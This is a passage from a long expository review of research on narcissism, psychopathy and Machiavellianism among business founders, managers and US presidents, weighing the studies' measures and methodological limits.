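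The link between narcissism and the intention to start a business is fairly weak. In *Narcissism and entrepreneurship*, Leung, Franken and colleagues (2021) analysed six datasets covering 4,798 people in France, Japan and the Netherlands. In three groups of Dutch students (182, 410 and 228 people), narcissism correlated with this intention at .23, .11 and .15. The average, weighted by sample size, is .15, about the same as the correlation between narcissism and becoming a leader.

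In two of these groups, the researchers also separated the parts of narcissism. A liking for leadership and authority correlated with intention at .28 and .14. The part that combines entitlement with a willingness to exploit others correlated at −.03 and .08, neither distinguishable from zero. As with leadership in organisations, the more malevolent side of narcissism seems to add nothing.

Machiavellianism may both increase and decrease people's interest in starting a business. *Bright or dark, vain or villainous?* (Hanson, Valentine and Shultz, 2023) found that Machiavellian young adults were keener to start a business than others with the same confidence, resilience and perseverance. But Machiavellians tended to have less of these qualities, which reduced their interest.

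Katrina Brownell, who published a review of dark traits in entrepreneurship with McMullen and O'Boyle in 2021, writes in *Do Nice Entrepreneurs Finish Last?* that entrepreneurship consistently attracts people high in any of the three traits, but that only narcissism is associated with better performance by the new company.

### Who actually starts one

Students can easily say they intend to found a company, but many never do. When Leung and colleagues compared entrepreneurs with salaried workers, the link with narcissism disappeared. The correlation was .03 in a sample of 2,036 people, where entrepreneurs scored about a twentieth of a standard deviation higher than employees, and −.06 in another of 1,024, where they scored about an eighth of a standard deviation lower.

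Narcissists may talk about founding companies more often than they found them. They may also found companies, fail and return to salaried work, in which case a survey taken at one moment would count them as employees. The choice of employees matters too. Leung and colleagues recruited both samples through a Dutch firm that provides coaching on entrepreneurship, so many of the salaried workers may have been thinking of starting a business.

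In a third comparison, founders scored much higher on narcissism than hired chief executives, with a correlation of .31, but the association fell to .13 once Leung and colleagues added control variables. The founders scored slightly lower than ordinary employees on the same four-statement scale, so the hired chief executives must have scored lower still. It would be surprising if the job of hired chief executive attracted unusually modest people. The groups may have differed in many ways, since the chief executives came from a separate project and were 96 per cent male, with an average age of 51.

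The main evidence on psychopathy comes from *Greed is good?* (Akhtar, Ahmetoglu and Chamorro-Premuzic, 2012), which surveyed 435 working adults, mostly in Britain, using the Levenson psychopathy questionnaire and questions about their business activities. Primary psychopathy, the callous and manipulative part, correlated at .21 with a measure that combined the number of businesses people had started, the number still operating, their employees and their income. That is three times the correlation assumed earlier between psychopathy and becoming a leader.

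The correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, sex and scores on a questionnaire about entrepreneurial personality. The only remaining effect of psychopathy was that callous people did less social entrepreneurship, such as starting projects to improve their community. However, the questionnaire includes statements about taking advantage of every profitable opportunity, and callous people may agree with these partly because they are callous. Controlling for the questionnaire scores could therefore remove some of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

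Only a fifth of the participants in Akhtar and colleagues' study were self-employed, and most of the rest were young or worked part-time. The table of correlations also gives an unexplained sample size of 1,099. A newer study of working adults, which PsyPost reported in 2026, likewise found that narcissism and psychopathy were associated with an entrepreneurial mindset, but people with that mindset have not necessarily founded a company.

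### What the largest studies measured

The largest studies of real founders did not measure dark traits. *The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023) used commercial software to estimate the Big Five traits, and 30 narrower facets of them, from the wording of tweets by 32,732 founders listed in Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups.

McCarthy and colleagues compared 4,400 founders whose companies had raised more than $100,000 with 6,685 employees. A program that used only the personality estimates correctly identified 77 per cent of the founders and 88 per cent of the employees. The founders differed most from the employees in being more adventurous, then in being less modest and more active. The researchers had chosen employees from occupations that produce almost no founders, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart than, for example,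 founders and sales managers would be.

Low modesty is the closest of these results to a dark trait, but founders use Twitter to promote their companies, so a founder who announces every new customer will look immodest even if he is modest in private. Researchers could in principle combine the 30 facets into a rough psychopathy score, as others have done with ratings of American presidents, but McCarthy and colleagues did not.

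They also looked at which companies succeeded, meaning that the company was sold, bought another company or listed its shares on a stock exchange. About 16 per cent of 21,187 start-ups did one of these. The researchers compared the highest score on each trait within each founding team, and successful teams tended to have higher maximums on several traits, including agreeableness. Successful companies also tended to have more founders, which raises the expected maximum by chance, so this is weak evidence against the idea that ruthless founders succeed. The most agreeable of three randomly chosen people will on average be .85 standard deviations above the population average.

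Columbia Business School describes a similar project by Freiberg and Matz, who estimated the Big Five traits of 10,500 founders from tweets and compared them with their companies' later results. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* (2026) reports much larger differences between founders and managers, with successful founders scoring between 0.83 and 1.77 standard deviations above corporate managers and aspiring entrepreneurs on its scale. But the researchers designed that scale around the characteristics of successful founders, so the gaps do not measure differences in psychopathy or narcissism.

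### Persuading people to pay

Findings on narcissism and fundraising conflict, probably because studies use different measures and look at different kinds of funder. Narcissism seems to hurt fundraising on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for projects in advance. *Fund me, I am fabulous!* (2020) analysed 59,538 campaigns by individual entrepreneurs and found that those who scored higher on an indirect measure of narcissism were less likely to reach their target. According to the business school SKEMA's *How narcissism prevents successful crowdfunding campaigns*, highly narcissistic entrepreneurs attracted 14 fewer backers than others and raised over $1,000 less. The average project had 64 backers and raised $5,000. The highly narcissistic entrepreneurs did worse even though they set lower targets and gave themselves more time.

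The second result is based on how often entrepreneurs used words such as "I" and "me", which is a weak measure of narcissism. An entrepreneur who often says "I" may just be running the project alone, and backers may worry that he will fall ill or lose interest. The sums are also far too small to make anyone powerful.

Narcissism may help founders who seek larger investments. In *No Better Fund Without Me!*, Brahmana and Kontesa found that founders of Indonesian start-ups who scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire were more likely to obtain funding.

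Researchers coded how founders behaved in 789 pitches on *Shark Tank*, an American television programme where entrepreneurs pitch to wealthy investors (Cobb County Courier, *What I learned from analyzing 789 'Shark Tank' pitches*). The University of Oklahoma reports that founders who sought admiration with charm and a grand vision were significantly more likely to get a deal. Those who showed narcissistic rivalry, by becoming defensive or aggressive or by dominating the conversation, often failed to get one even when their businesses were strong.

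Some of the aggression may have been a result of failure rather than its cause, because a founder who is losing a deal has more reason to become defensive. Producers also choose the contestants and edit the pitches. Still, it seems plausible that investors like charm and dislike hostility. This would favour the less harmful side of narcissism but do little to screen out a callous founder who can control his temper during a pitch.

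### Staying in business

Founders' narcissism has little relationship with how large their businesses become, at least among small firms. Leung and colleagues surveyed 257 owners in France and 340 in Japan. Narcissism's correlation with the number of employees was .03 in France and .02 in Japan, and its correlation with turnover was −.02 and .07. Of the eight correlations they calculated for business success, the only clear one was .22, between French owners' narcissism and how well they thought they were doing compared with their main competitor. This may reflect narcissists' tendency to think they are beating their competitors.

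In the French sample, different parts of narcissism correlated with firm size in opposite directions. Owners who liked to lead had slightly more employees (r = .16), while entitled and exploitative owners had slightly fewer (r = −.13). Leung and colleagues did not follow the firms over time, so they could not tell whether either kind of owner was more likely to go bankrupt before the survey.

Across two studies, Brownell, Quinn and Bolinger (2024) found in *The Triad Divided* that more narcissistic founders had better-performing companies, while founders with moderate psychopathy or Machiavellianism did better than those with extreme levels. According to USC Marshall, a business school, Brownell explains that founders with moderate levels of these traits discouraged personal conflicts in their teams, so people shared more of what they knew.

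*The role of narcissism in entrepreneurial activity* (Burger, Kanbach and Kraus, 2023) reviews the wider literature and concludes that narcissism may help in the early stages but mostly does harm later. It also cautions that studies define and measure narcissism differently. If that conclusion is right, many narcissistic founders would eventually lose their positions, provided somebody could remove them.

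### Shares that keep founders in charge

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board and the board can dismiss the chief executive. Some technology companies have two classes of shares, with one vote for each of the public's shares and ten for each of the founder's. A founder who holds all the ten-vote shares has a majority of the votes if he owns more than one eleventh (about 9 per cent) of the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through such shares, although he owns a minority of the company.

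Such shares protect considerate founders as well as callous ones, so they alone do not make dark traits more common. But because they protect founders from later dismissal, a trait that helps founders rise can remain just as common among them even if it makes them worse at running the company.

Founders also have to bargain for these shares, and those who care most about control will presumably bargain hardest. Some will want control in order to dominate others, and some in order to protect a long-term project from impatient shareholders. Investors may find it hard to tell these motives apart, particularly when they are competing to invest in the company.

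A founder can be hard to remove even without special shares. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder, in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. This shows how much a founder's position can depend on employees, but it is not evidence about Altman's personality.

### The founders of the largest companies

None of these studies provides validated dark-trait scores for founders of the largest technology companies or of AI laboratories as a group. The closest data are personality estimates based on tweets, which cover only the Big Five traits. Data on ordinary founders are a poor substitute because their companies are much smaller. The businesses in Leung's study averaged about five employees in France and about 14 in Japan.

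Risk-taking could make the founders of giant companies very different from these owners. In the earlier example, people who took bigger gambles had the same average success as others, but their results were 20 per cent more spread out. Founders like that would be about ten times as likely as other founders to reach a level of success that only one in ten thousand ordinary founders reaches. A survey of small businesses would still show no link between the trait and average success.

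Press portraits cannot show how common dark traits are among founders. Leung and colleagues point out that newspapers often associate famous entrepreneurs with narcissism, but journalists prefer to write about flamboyant or cruel founders because decent ones make duller stories. Even an accurate portrait of one ruthless founder would not show how many others there are.

Founders of younger companies are willing to answer questionnaires. Burger, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *From Ego to Equity*, surveyed 540 founders of high-growth start-ups in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with a 16-item narcissism scale. But a sample of that size probably includes no one who will build one of the world's largest companies. Researchers could instead select the largest technology companies and AI laboratories by a fixed rule and ask early employees and former co-founders to rate the founders anonymously.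 They would need the same ratings for founders of less successful companies from the same years, because people who have left a company may judge its founder harshly whether or not the company became large.

Researchers could infer little about future founders from even a perfect study of this kind, because the group is so small. If they assessed 50 founders and none reached the cut-off for psychopathy, the underlying rate could still be as high as 6 per cent.

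## Boldness and meanness: which part of psychopathy helps people rise

An executive who charms investors, stays calm in a crisis and feels nothing for the people he fires would score high on many psychopathy scales. His charm and calm have probably helped his career, but it is less clear that his coldness has. Most studies of psychopathy at work combine these qualities in a single score, so their results don't show which of them matters.

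### Three components

In 2009 Christopher Patrick, Don Fowles and Robert Krueger proposed dividing psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Boldness is social dominance, low fear and resilience to stress. Meanness is a callous, exploitative lack of concern for others, and disinhibition is impulsiveness and poor self-control. Suppose a company is about to run out of money. A bold finance director stays calm and persuades the bank to wait another month. A mean one blames an innocent deputy and has her dismissed, while a disinhibited one sends the bank an insulting email.

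The questionnaire for this model, the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, has 58 statements. According to Sarah Francis Smith's *Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace* (2013), 19 measure boldness, 19 meanness and 20 disinhibition. One boldness statement is about being a born leader, one meanness statement is about not minding if someone you dislike gets hurt, and one disinhibition statement is about jumping into things without thinking.

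The components of psychopathy do not always go together. *As Far as the Eye Can See* reports that, in a sample of about a hundred people, meanness correlated with both boldness (r = .43) and disinhibition (r = .53), but boldness and disinhibition had no clear relationship (r = .14).

The PPI-R measures three similar traits. Fearless dominance is its name for boldness, coldheartedness is close to meanness, and self-centred impulsivity combines disinhibition with a tendency to exploit and blame others. In the short form, 21 of the 56 statements measure boldness and only seven measure coldheartedness, so a person's total score depends far more on boldness than on coldheartedness.

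Because of this weighting, people can score as psychopaths without being crueller than anyone else. Suppose a group of managers is a third of a standard deviation bolder than the public but equally coldhearted and impulsive. Going by the norms for the short form, about 10 per cent of them would reach a T-score of 65, the cut-off in the Australian studies, compared with 6.7 per cent of the public.

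A total score can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. In Lilienfeld and colleagues' online survey of 3,388 people, bolder people earned slightly more (r = .06) and more impulsive people earned less (r = −.15). The total score correlated with income at −.06, which alone would suggest that psychopathy slightly lowers earnings.

### What managers have more of

The same survey gives the clearest breakdown of the difference between managers and other people. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* reports these results:

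| Score | Managers minus non-managers, in standard deviations | Correlation with number of leadership positions held |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 0.36 | .15 |
| Self-centred impulsivity | 0.07 | .09 |
| Coldheartedness | 0.05 | .05 |
| Total | 0.21 | .13 |

Boldness accounts for about three quarters of the gap in total scores. The differences in impulsivity and coldheartedness are too small to distinguish from zero, even in a sample this large. The coldheartedness scale is short and not very reliable, but correcting for that would raise the difference in coldheartedness to only about 0.06.

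In this survey, the researchers counted anyone who had ever held a management position as a manager, and their examples ranged from heading a company to heading a group project. Nearly two thirds of the participants qualified. The participants were an unusual group, because they had come to the survey through a magazine article about what people can learn from psychopaths. Their boldness was close to the norm, but they scored almost a standard deviation above the norm on impulsivity and coldheartedness.

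Sex may explain some of the difference in boldness between managers and non-managers. Men scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than women on boldness, and the researchers adjusted the comparison for education but not for sex. If men made up 55 per cent of the managers and 40 per cent of the non-managers, that alone would produce a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers also could not adjust for age, because the survey did not ask for it, and older people have had more chances to become managers.

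Smith found much the same pattern in a smaller sample with better questions about leadership. She paid 312 North American adults to complete three psychopathy questionnaires and a list of 13 leadership activities, such as running for office or holding a formal leadership position at work. Bolder people had done more of these activities. Boldness explained 8 per cent of the variation among men and 15 per cent among women, or correlations of about .28 and .39. Meanness and disinhibition had no significant relationship with leadership activities, and neither did total scores on the Levenson questionnaire, which does not measure boldness. People who scored high on the Levenson questionnaire's impulsivity scale had taken part in fewer activities.

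Part of this link may be circular, because boldness scales ask people how good they are at influencing others, and someone who has chaired a committee has some reason to think he is good at it. But Smith also found that the narrower boldness scales for fearlessness and resistance to stress correlated with leadership activities. Neither study can show whether boldness came before leadership or resulted from it.

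Boldness may begin to matter when people choose a career. In a study in the journal *Personality and Individual Differences*, researchers measured seven narrow dark traits in 609 students at an American university, and two weeks later asked the students how much they would like various kinds of work. The researchers used network analysis to estimate how strongly each trait was linked to each interest after accounting for all the other traits and interests. *Scientists have found a link between dark personality traits and the drive for leadership*, an article on the Russian website takoekino.pro, reports that boldness was linked to an interest in leadership and prestige, and meanness to an interest in solitary technical work. The openly hostile traits had weaker links to an interest in leadership.

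Holistic News' *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident* reports the same result for meanness but links boldness to medicine, nursing and emergency work. Both findings on boldness could be true, since a trait can be linked to several interests. Meanness doesn't seem to draw students towards positions of power either way, though many of these students will end up in jobs they didn't have in mind at twenty.

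### Three accounts of the successful psychopath

Some researchers think that "successful psychopath" is a contradiction in terms, because a personality disorder by definition impairs a person's life. Those who accept the idea have found such people hard to locate. *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath* (Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2014) describes how Cathy Widom advertised in Boston in the 1970s for charming, aggressive and carefree people good at "looking after number one". Several respondents were business managers or investment bankers, but many had been arrested.

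There are three main accounts of how psychopathic traits could go with success:

- **Milder severity.** Successful psychopaths have the same traits as those in prison, but to a lesser degree. If this is right, leaders with moderate scores should do better than those with very high ones.
- **Control by another trait.** Intelligence, self-control or a good upbringing directs the psychopathic traits towards legal ends. Psychopathy should then do less damage in leaders who have that protection.
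- **A different mix.** Successful psychopaths have more of some components and less of others, such as high boldness with little disinhibition. In that case, the components should have different effects on how well people lead.

The second account draws heavily on the work of the psychologist David Lykken. He thought that heroes and psychopaths share a fearless temperament, and that influences such as warm parenting help determine which of the two a fearless child becomes (Costello, Unterberger and colleagues, 2018, *Psychopathy and Pride*).

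In *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* (2021), Vergauwe, Hofmans and colleagues compared all three accounts and four combinations of them. They used two samples of leader-subordinate pairs, one of 178 and one of 668. The leaders described their own psychopathic traits, and the subordinates rated the leaders' charisma and three aspects of their performance. In both samples, different components of psychopathy had different effects. The researchers found little sign that moderate scores worked best or that another trait changed the effect of psychopathy.

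This supports the third account but doesn't rule out the other two. Curves and interactions are harder to detect than simple correlations, and a study of 668 pairs could easily miss a slight one. Landay and colleagues, who had 92 samples, did find slight curves. Everyone in Vergauwe's study was already a leader, so the results are about leading well, and a different mix of traits may help people get chosen as leaders.

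### Is boldness part of psychopathy?

If boldness separates leaders from other people, it matters whether boldness is psychopathic. Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam (2011) argue that it probably isn't. *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network* combined 61 samples of people who had completed versions of that inventory. Impulsivity and the total score were related to other measures of psychopathy and to antisocial conduct. Boldness was only weakly related to other psychopathy measures and hardly at all to crime, aggression or drug use. It was most clearly related to being cheerful, sociable and free of anxiety.

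Later evidence is broadly consistent with this. *Interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing* (Weiss, 2021) cites two meta-analyses that found at best a small link between boldness and antisocial behaviour, which by the usual convention means a correlation of around .1. Few people would call a trait psychopathic if it mainly made people calm and pleasant to be around.

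In *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy* (2012), Lilienfeld, who helped design the PPI, replied with Patrick, Benning and colleagues that Miller and Lynam come close to assuming their conclusion. If psychopathy includes only harmful traits by definition, any evidence that boldness is useful will count against including it. Lilienfeld and his colleagues point out that mania is undoubtedly a disorder, although it can bring confidence and creativity. They also quote Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern concept of psychopathy. He wrote that the typical psychopath looks like a happy and well-adjusted person.

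Their main evidence comes from studies that sorted prisoners into types. Some psychopathic prisoners are anxious and hot-tempered, while others are calm and emotionally stable. In a 2004 study by Hicks and colleagues, the calm type scored .88 standard deviations higher on boldness than the hot-tempered type, and .73 higher than prisoners who were not psychopaths. But the study used the same personality questionnaire both to sort the prisoners and to estimate their boldness, so the calm type was almost bound to score higher.

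A 2010 study by Poythress and colleagues is more convincing. It found differences in boldness of .58 between the calm and anxious types, and .73 between the calm type and offenders who had antisocial personality disorder without psychopathy. These researchers had also sorted people partly by anxiety, but the differences were still .55 and .64 when they looked only at the social side of boldness, which covers charm and influence. Boldness therefore seems to distinguish one kind of psychopath from another. This is compatible with Miller and Lynam's finding that boldness is only weakly related to other psychopathy measures, because many bold people may not be psychopaths.

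Defenders of boldness also say that it can disguise the more harmful traits, because a callous and dishonest person who is charming and relaxed will find it easier to gain trust and avoid detection. If this is how psychopaths rise, boldness should help people most when they also have those traits. Smith tested something close to this and found that boldness and impulsivity did not interact in predicting how many leadership activities people had taken part in. The two traits did interact in predicting misconduct at work, such as stealing supplies or bullying colleagues. Impulsivity explained 36 per cent of the variation in misconduct among bolder people and 25 per cent among less bold people. The interaction was small, adding only 1 per cent to what the two traits explained separately. Smith did not test the combination of boldness and meanness.

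For research on leaders, the dispute over whether boldness is part of psychopathy is largely about terminology. Researchers who count boldness will find more psychopathy among managers than those who leave it out, even if they study the same people. Asking directly whether leaders are meaner is more useful.

### Are leaders meaner than other people?

Most of the evidence suggests that meanness does not help people rise, at least in ordinary organisations. Managers in Lilienfeld's survey were hardly colder than others, and Smith found no link between meanness and leadership activities. Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable students later gained no more power than agreeable ones.

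Meanness may even hold people back slightly. Among equally bold people in Lilienfeld's survey, the published figures imply a correlation of about −.08 between coldheartedness and having been a manager. The comparison needs to hold boldness constant because managers were bolder, and boldness correlated with coldheartedness at .53, which alone would make managers noticeably colder. The effect is small and the sample unusual, but the result fits Smith's finding that mean people were less likely to describe themselves as leaders who inspire and support their followers.

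The 87 people in the survey with physically dangerous occupations, such as police officers, soldiers and firefighters, were an exception. They were bolder than people in safer jobs, but also 0.47 standard deviations colder. Some of them may have become colder on the job. But if cold people are more likely to join the army or the police, a country whose rulers come from those professions could have colder rulers than one whose rulers come from business or law.

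Two studies using the Levenson questionnaire also seem to show that callousness helps people rise. Spencer and Byrne found more primary psychopathy, the callous part, among an advertising agency's senior managers, and Akhtar and colleagues linked it to entrepreneurial activity. In Smith's sample, however, people who scored high on primary psychopathy also tended to score higher on boldness on the PPI-R, so boldness could explain some of the apparent advantage of callousness in those studies.

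The managers in Babiak and colleagues' study are harder to explain in this way. The PCL-R gives boldness little weight, so a person cannot reach 30 out of 40 just by being calm and charming. The eight managers above that cut-off must also have scored high on callousness and manipulation. If Babiak scored them correctly, a few very mean people were doing well enough for their companies to invest in them, even though meanness brings no advantage on average.

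Selection for boldness could also raise the number of mean leaders, if bold people tend to be meaner. If boldness correlates with success at .20 and meanness has no effect of its own, the selection model predicts that about 9 per cent of one-in-a-million leaders would be among the boldest 1 per cent of the population. If boldness and meanness also correlate at .43, as reported in *As Far as the Eye Can See*, nearly 3 per cent of these leaders would be among the meanest 1 per cent.

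However, Smith found that meanness correlated negatively with the PPI-R's measure of boldness. If the true correlation were −.20, the same preference for bold leaders would make very mean people rarer among the leaders than in the population. Only about 0.6 per cent of the leaders would be among the meanest 1 per cent of the population.

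## United States presidents as rated by their biographers

Most of the evidence on boldness and meanness comes from managers, students and online volunteers, none of whom hold exceptional power. But psychologists have also used biographers' descriptions to estimate the traits of almost every American president. These estimates suggest that presidents are bolder, more narcissistic and probably less honest than other Americans, though it is much less clear that they are meaner.

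### From biographers' answers to psychopathy scores

Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer recruited 121 experts, mostly biographers, journalists and scholars. A few had known a president personally. History News Network's *How Psychologists Rate Presidents* mentions one of them, Richard Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman. Rubenzer and Faschingbauer published the first results with Deniz Ones in *Assessing the U.S. presidents using the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* (2000), which covered all 41 presidents up to Bill Clinton. George W. Bush was added to the dataset later. *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013) reports that Rubenzer and Faschingbauer rated him themselves after reading biographies.

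Each expert answered 596 questions about what a president was like in the five years before he took office. Of these, 240 made up the observer version of a standard Big Five questionnaire, which also measures six narrower facets of each trait, such as assertiveness for extraversion and modesty for agreeableness. Some experts rated more than one president. The 177 ratings average about four per president, but some presidents had ten or more raters and six had only one.

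In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) estimated the presidents' psychopathic traits from the Big Five answers. For boldness and impulsive antisociality, they used formulas that other researchers had developed from people who completed both the Big Five questionnaire and a psychopathy questionnaire. The formulas accounted for 68 to 79 per cent of the variation in those people's psychopathy scores. Lilienfeld and colleagues also estimated the two main parts of the PCL-R, Factor 1 (glibness, self-importance and lack of guilt) and Factor 2 (an impulsive, antisocial way of life).

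Watts and colleagues estimated grandiose narcissism more simply, by adding up the facets that earlier research had linked to it, such as high assertiveness and low modesty.

### Presidents compared with other Americans

Both teams compared the presidents' average scores with published norms for the questionnaire:

| Estimated trait | Presidents minus norm, in standard deviations | Average correlation between two raters |
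|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 0.42 | .56 |
| Impulsive antisociality | 0.06 | .34 |
| PCL-R Factor 1 | 0.74 | .31 |
| PCL-R Factor 2 | 0.13 | .42 |
| Grandiose narcissism | 0.78 | .68 |
| Vulnerable narcissism | 0.01 | .33 |
| Features of narcissistic personality disorder | 1.05 | .53 |

The norms come from the observer version of the questionnaire, so biographers' ratings are compared with other observers' ratings rather than with people's flattering descriptions of themselves. But the observers who rate ordinary people are usually family, friends or acquaintances, who have rarely read the person's private letters or heard from his or her enemies. Biographers have often done both, which could make presidents look more deceitful and self-important than they would if family or friends had rated them.

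The norms may also exaggerate how bold presidents are. All 42 were men, and neither paper describes an adjustment for sex. Men scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than women on boldness in the online survey described earlier. If half of the norm group were women and observers' ratings show the same difference, an average man would score about 0.32 above the norm, which is most of the 0.42 by which the presidents exceeded it. The norms also describe modern Americans, and it is unknown how Americans in the time of the early presidents would have scored.

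The gap in narcissism is harder to explain away, and it is almost exactly the 0.79 that the selection model predicts for people who win one-in-a-million contests. The match is partly luck, because the published figures imply that both teams measured the gaps against the spread among presidents, whereas the model uses the spread in the population.

### Bold presidents and their performance

Theodore Roosevelt had the highest boldness score, followed by John F. Kennedy, Franklin Roosevelt and Ronald Reagan. William Howard Taft had the lowest, three standard deviations below Theodore Roosevelt. The middle of the ranking is less reliable. Zachary Taylor's sixth place, for example, is based on one rater's scores.

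Lilienfeld and colleagues compared these scores with two large American polls in which historians rated each president's performance. Historians tended to rate bolder presidents higher overall, and on persuading the public, handling crises, setting an agenda and dealing with Congress. Boldness explained 3 to 6 per cent of the variation in most of these ratings, equivalent to correlations of about .17 to .25. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the researchers calculated them from the number of ratings instead of the number of presidents. Smith and colleagues report in their article on successful psychopaths that bolder presidents were also more likely to have been war heroes.

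Boldness was not clearly related to winning elections. Its link with re-election was close to zero, and its link with winning by a landslide was not statistically significant, although Smith and colleagues later listed it among the findings. The study covers only men who became president, so boldness could still help a politician reach the White House even if it makes no difference to his margin of victory once he is a nominee.

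Impulsive antisociality was largely unrelated to historians' judgements of performance, but it was related to misconduct. Presidents who scored high on it were more likely to face impeachment resolutions, and the experts thought they tolerated more unethical behaviour by their subordinates. They also scored worse on a list of 20 signs of bad character, such as bullying, stealing and extramarital affairs. Boldness was not related to any of these three measures of misconduct.

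The impeachment result has the advantage of coming from the historical record. However, any member of the House can introduce an impeachment resolution, so having one is a weak sign of wrongdoing. Lilienfeld and colleagues got similar results when they counted only the three presidents whom the House had impeached or was about to impeach. They list these as Jackson, Nixon and Clinton, but the House impeached Andrew Johnson, not Andrew Jackson, so either the text or the data is wrong. With only three cases, a mistake in the data could change the result.

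### Narcissism, greatness and misconduct

Lyndon Johnson had the highest score for grandiose narcissism, ahead of Theodore Roosevelt, Andrew Jackson, Franklin Roosevelt and Kennedy. Watts and colleagues found that more narcissistic presidents did better in a combination of 12 surveys of presidential greatness. Historians also rated them higher on persuasion, crisis management and agenda setting. More narcissistic presidents were more likely to have won the popular vote, but among presidents who served a single term or less, the more narcissistic were more likely to have lost a bid for re-election.

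Narcissistic presidents also abused their positions more, broke more rules and had more affairs, according to the experts who rated them. They were more likely to face impeachment too. Nixon, Clinton and Andrew Johnson, who all faced it, rank sixth, seventh and ninth on narcissism, but Nixon and Johnson are both well below average on boldness.

The experts' ratings of misconduct probably overstate its link with narcissism, because a biographer who dislikes a president may rate him as both more narcissistic and more unethical. Narcissism explained 11 per cent of the variation in unethical behaviour when the same experts rated both, but it was unrelated to a separate historical measure of whether the president or his senior officials had been involved in scandals.

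When Watts and colleagues held extraversion constant, nearly all the links between narcissism and good performance disappeared, while the links with misconduct grew stronger. When they held agreeableness constant, the links with misconduct disappeared. Narcissistic presidents seem to do well because they are outgoing and to misbehave because they are disagreeable. The extraversion result resembles the finding that extraversion accounts for narcissists' advantage in becoming leaders.

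Presidents' narcissism has also risen over time, and extraversion seems to explain this too. The rise was no longer significant when Watts and colleagues controlled for extraversion, but it remained when they controlled for agreeableness. According to History News Network, recent presidents are at about the 90th percentile for extraversion, while early ones tended to be more introverted than most Americans today. Radio and television may have favoured candidates who enjoy an audience. Some of the change may also come from differences in the evidence, since biographers can watch film of Reagan telling jokes but know James Madison mainly from documents. The trend does not show that presidents have become more malevolent.

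### What the biographers already knew

The experts were supposed to describe each president as he was before he took office, but they knew how his presidency had turned out. Someone rating Abraham Lincoln as he was in 1858 cannot forget that Lincoln went on to win the Civil War. If historians consider a president great, his biographer may describe him as having been forceful all along.

Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that the experts did not know they were rating boldness, and that boldness was related to outcomes few people would connect with it, such as good relations with Congress. They also point out that the results hardly changed when they left out historians who had rated both personality and performance. Two British polls with entirely separate raters gave broadly similar results, although in one the link between boldness and overall ranking was not quite statistically significant.

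Using separate raters does not solve the problem if they have all absorbed the same reputation. Historians agree closely about presidents. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* reports that a composite of 12 measures of greatness has a reliability of .99, where 1 would be perfect. Some of this agreement presumably reflects how well presidents governed, but reputation also depends on other things. For example, assassination raises a president's rating about as much as five years in office. Lilienfeld and colleagues also cite Theodore Roosevelt's nicknames, such as "The Lion", as support for his high score, but the nicknames are not independent evidence because his biographers knew them too.

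However, a simple tendency to credit great presidents with good qualities would not produce these results. Lincoln, whom historians usually place near the top, scores below the average president on boldness. Great presidents also scored higher on narcissism, and History News Network reports that the more successful presidents were more inclined to lie and deceive, when the same tendency should have made them look modest and honest. Reputation could still have influenced the ratings, because historians may expect a great president to be a little devious.

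The small number of presidents is another limitation. With 42 cases, a simple correlation has to reach about .30 to be statistically significant. The main tables in the boldness study contain 124 tests, and about six would be significant by chance alone. Boldness was significant in 14 of its 31 tests, far more than chance would predict, but many of these tests measure nearly the same thing. When the researchers controlled for time in office, the link between boldness and overall performance was no longer significant in any of the polls for which they report the result, although links with persuasion and leadership ability remained.

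A better study would give raters letters and newspaper reports from before each presidency, with the names removed as far as possible. It would also include politicians who ran for president and lost, to distinguish traits linked to seeking the office from those linked to winning it.

### Obama and Trump

The boldness study leaves out Barack Obama because there were no comparable expert ratings of him. *Personality and Presidential Decision Making* (Immelman, 2012) describes a profile of Obama drawn from biographies and published reports, using an inventory of 34 normal and maladaptive personality patterns. This inventory differs from the instrument used in the boldness study, and the profile is the researchers' own synthesis rather than an average of independent biographers' ratings.

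Donald Trump has had many more raters, but most of them, including the specialists who gave him the unfavourable ratings mentioned earlier, knew him from public appearances. Ten of those specialists rated him before the 2016 election, so their ratings could not have been influenced by how his presidency went. In *Voters’ Attributions of Psychopathic Traits to Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton*, voters rated both candidates on 17 items adapted from the PCL-R, on a scale from "never" to "very often". Their answers show how they perceived the candidates and cannot be converted into PCL-R scores.

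*Dimensions of pathological narcissism and intention to vote for Donald Trump* notes that several mental health experts have also published opinions that Trump appears pathologically narcissistic. These experts chose to publish their opinions, so they are not a representative panel, and they were judging a sitting or prospective president during a political fight. Adding any of these ratings to the ranking of the 42 earlier presidents would be a mistake, because Trump's raters used different questionnaires and described him as a candidate or president, while the biographers described men in the years before they took office.

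### Are presidents meaner than other people?

The best evidence that presidents are meaner than average is their score on Factor 1 of the PCL-R, which is 0.74 standard deviations above the norm, a larger gap than for boldness. The two scores correlate at only .16 among presidents, so boldness cannot explain much of the Factor 1 gap. Presidents with high Factor 1 scores also scored worse on the list of bad character and were more likely to face impeachment resolutions. More surprisingly, they were more likely to have won by a landslide.

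But Factor 1 mixes callousness with dishonesty and self-importance, so presidents could score high on it by being devious and vain. They do seem devious. History News Network describes presidents as more assertive, more ambitious, more traditional in their values and less straightforward than average Americans. NNBW's *Psychologists rate what makes a great president* quotes a paper in which Rubenzer and his colleagues wrote that less straightforward presidents were "not above tricking, cajoling, bullying, or lying if necessary". Their list of ways presidents differ from the public does not include a lack of compassion, which they probably would have mentioned if the experts had found presidents unusually cold.

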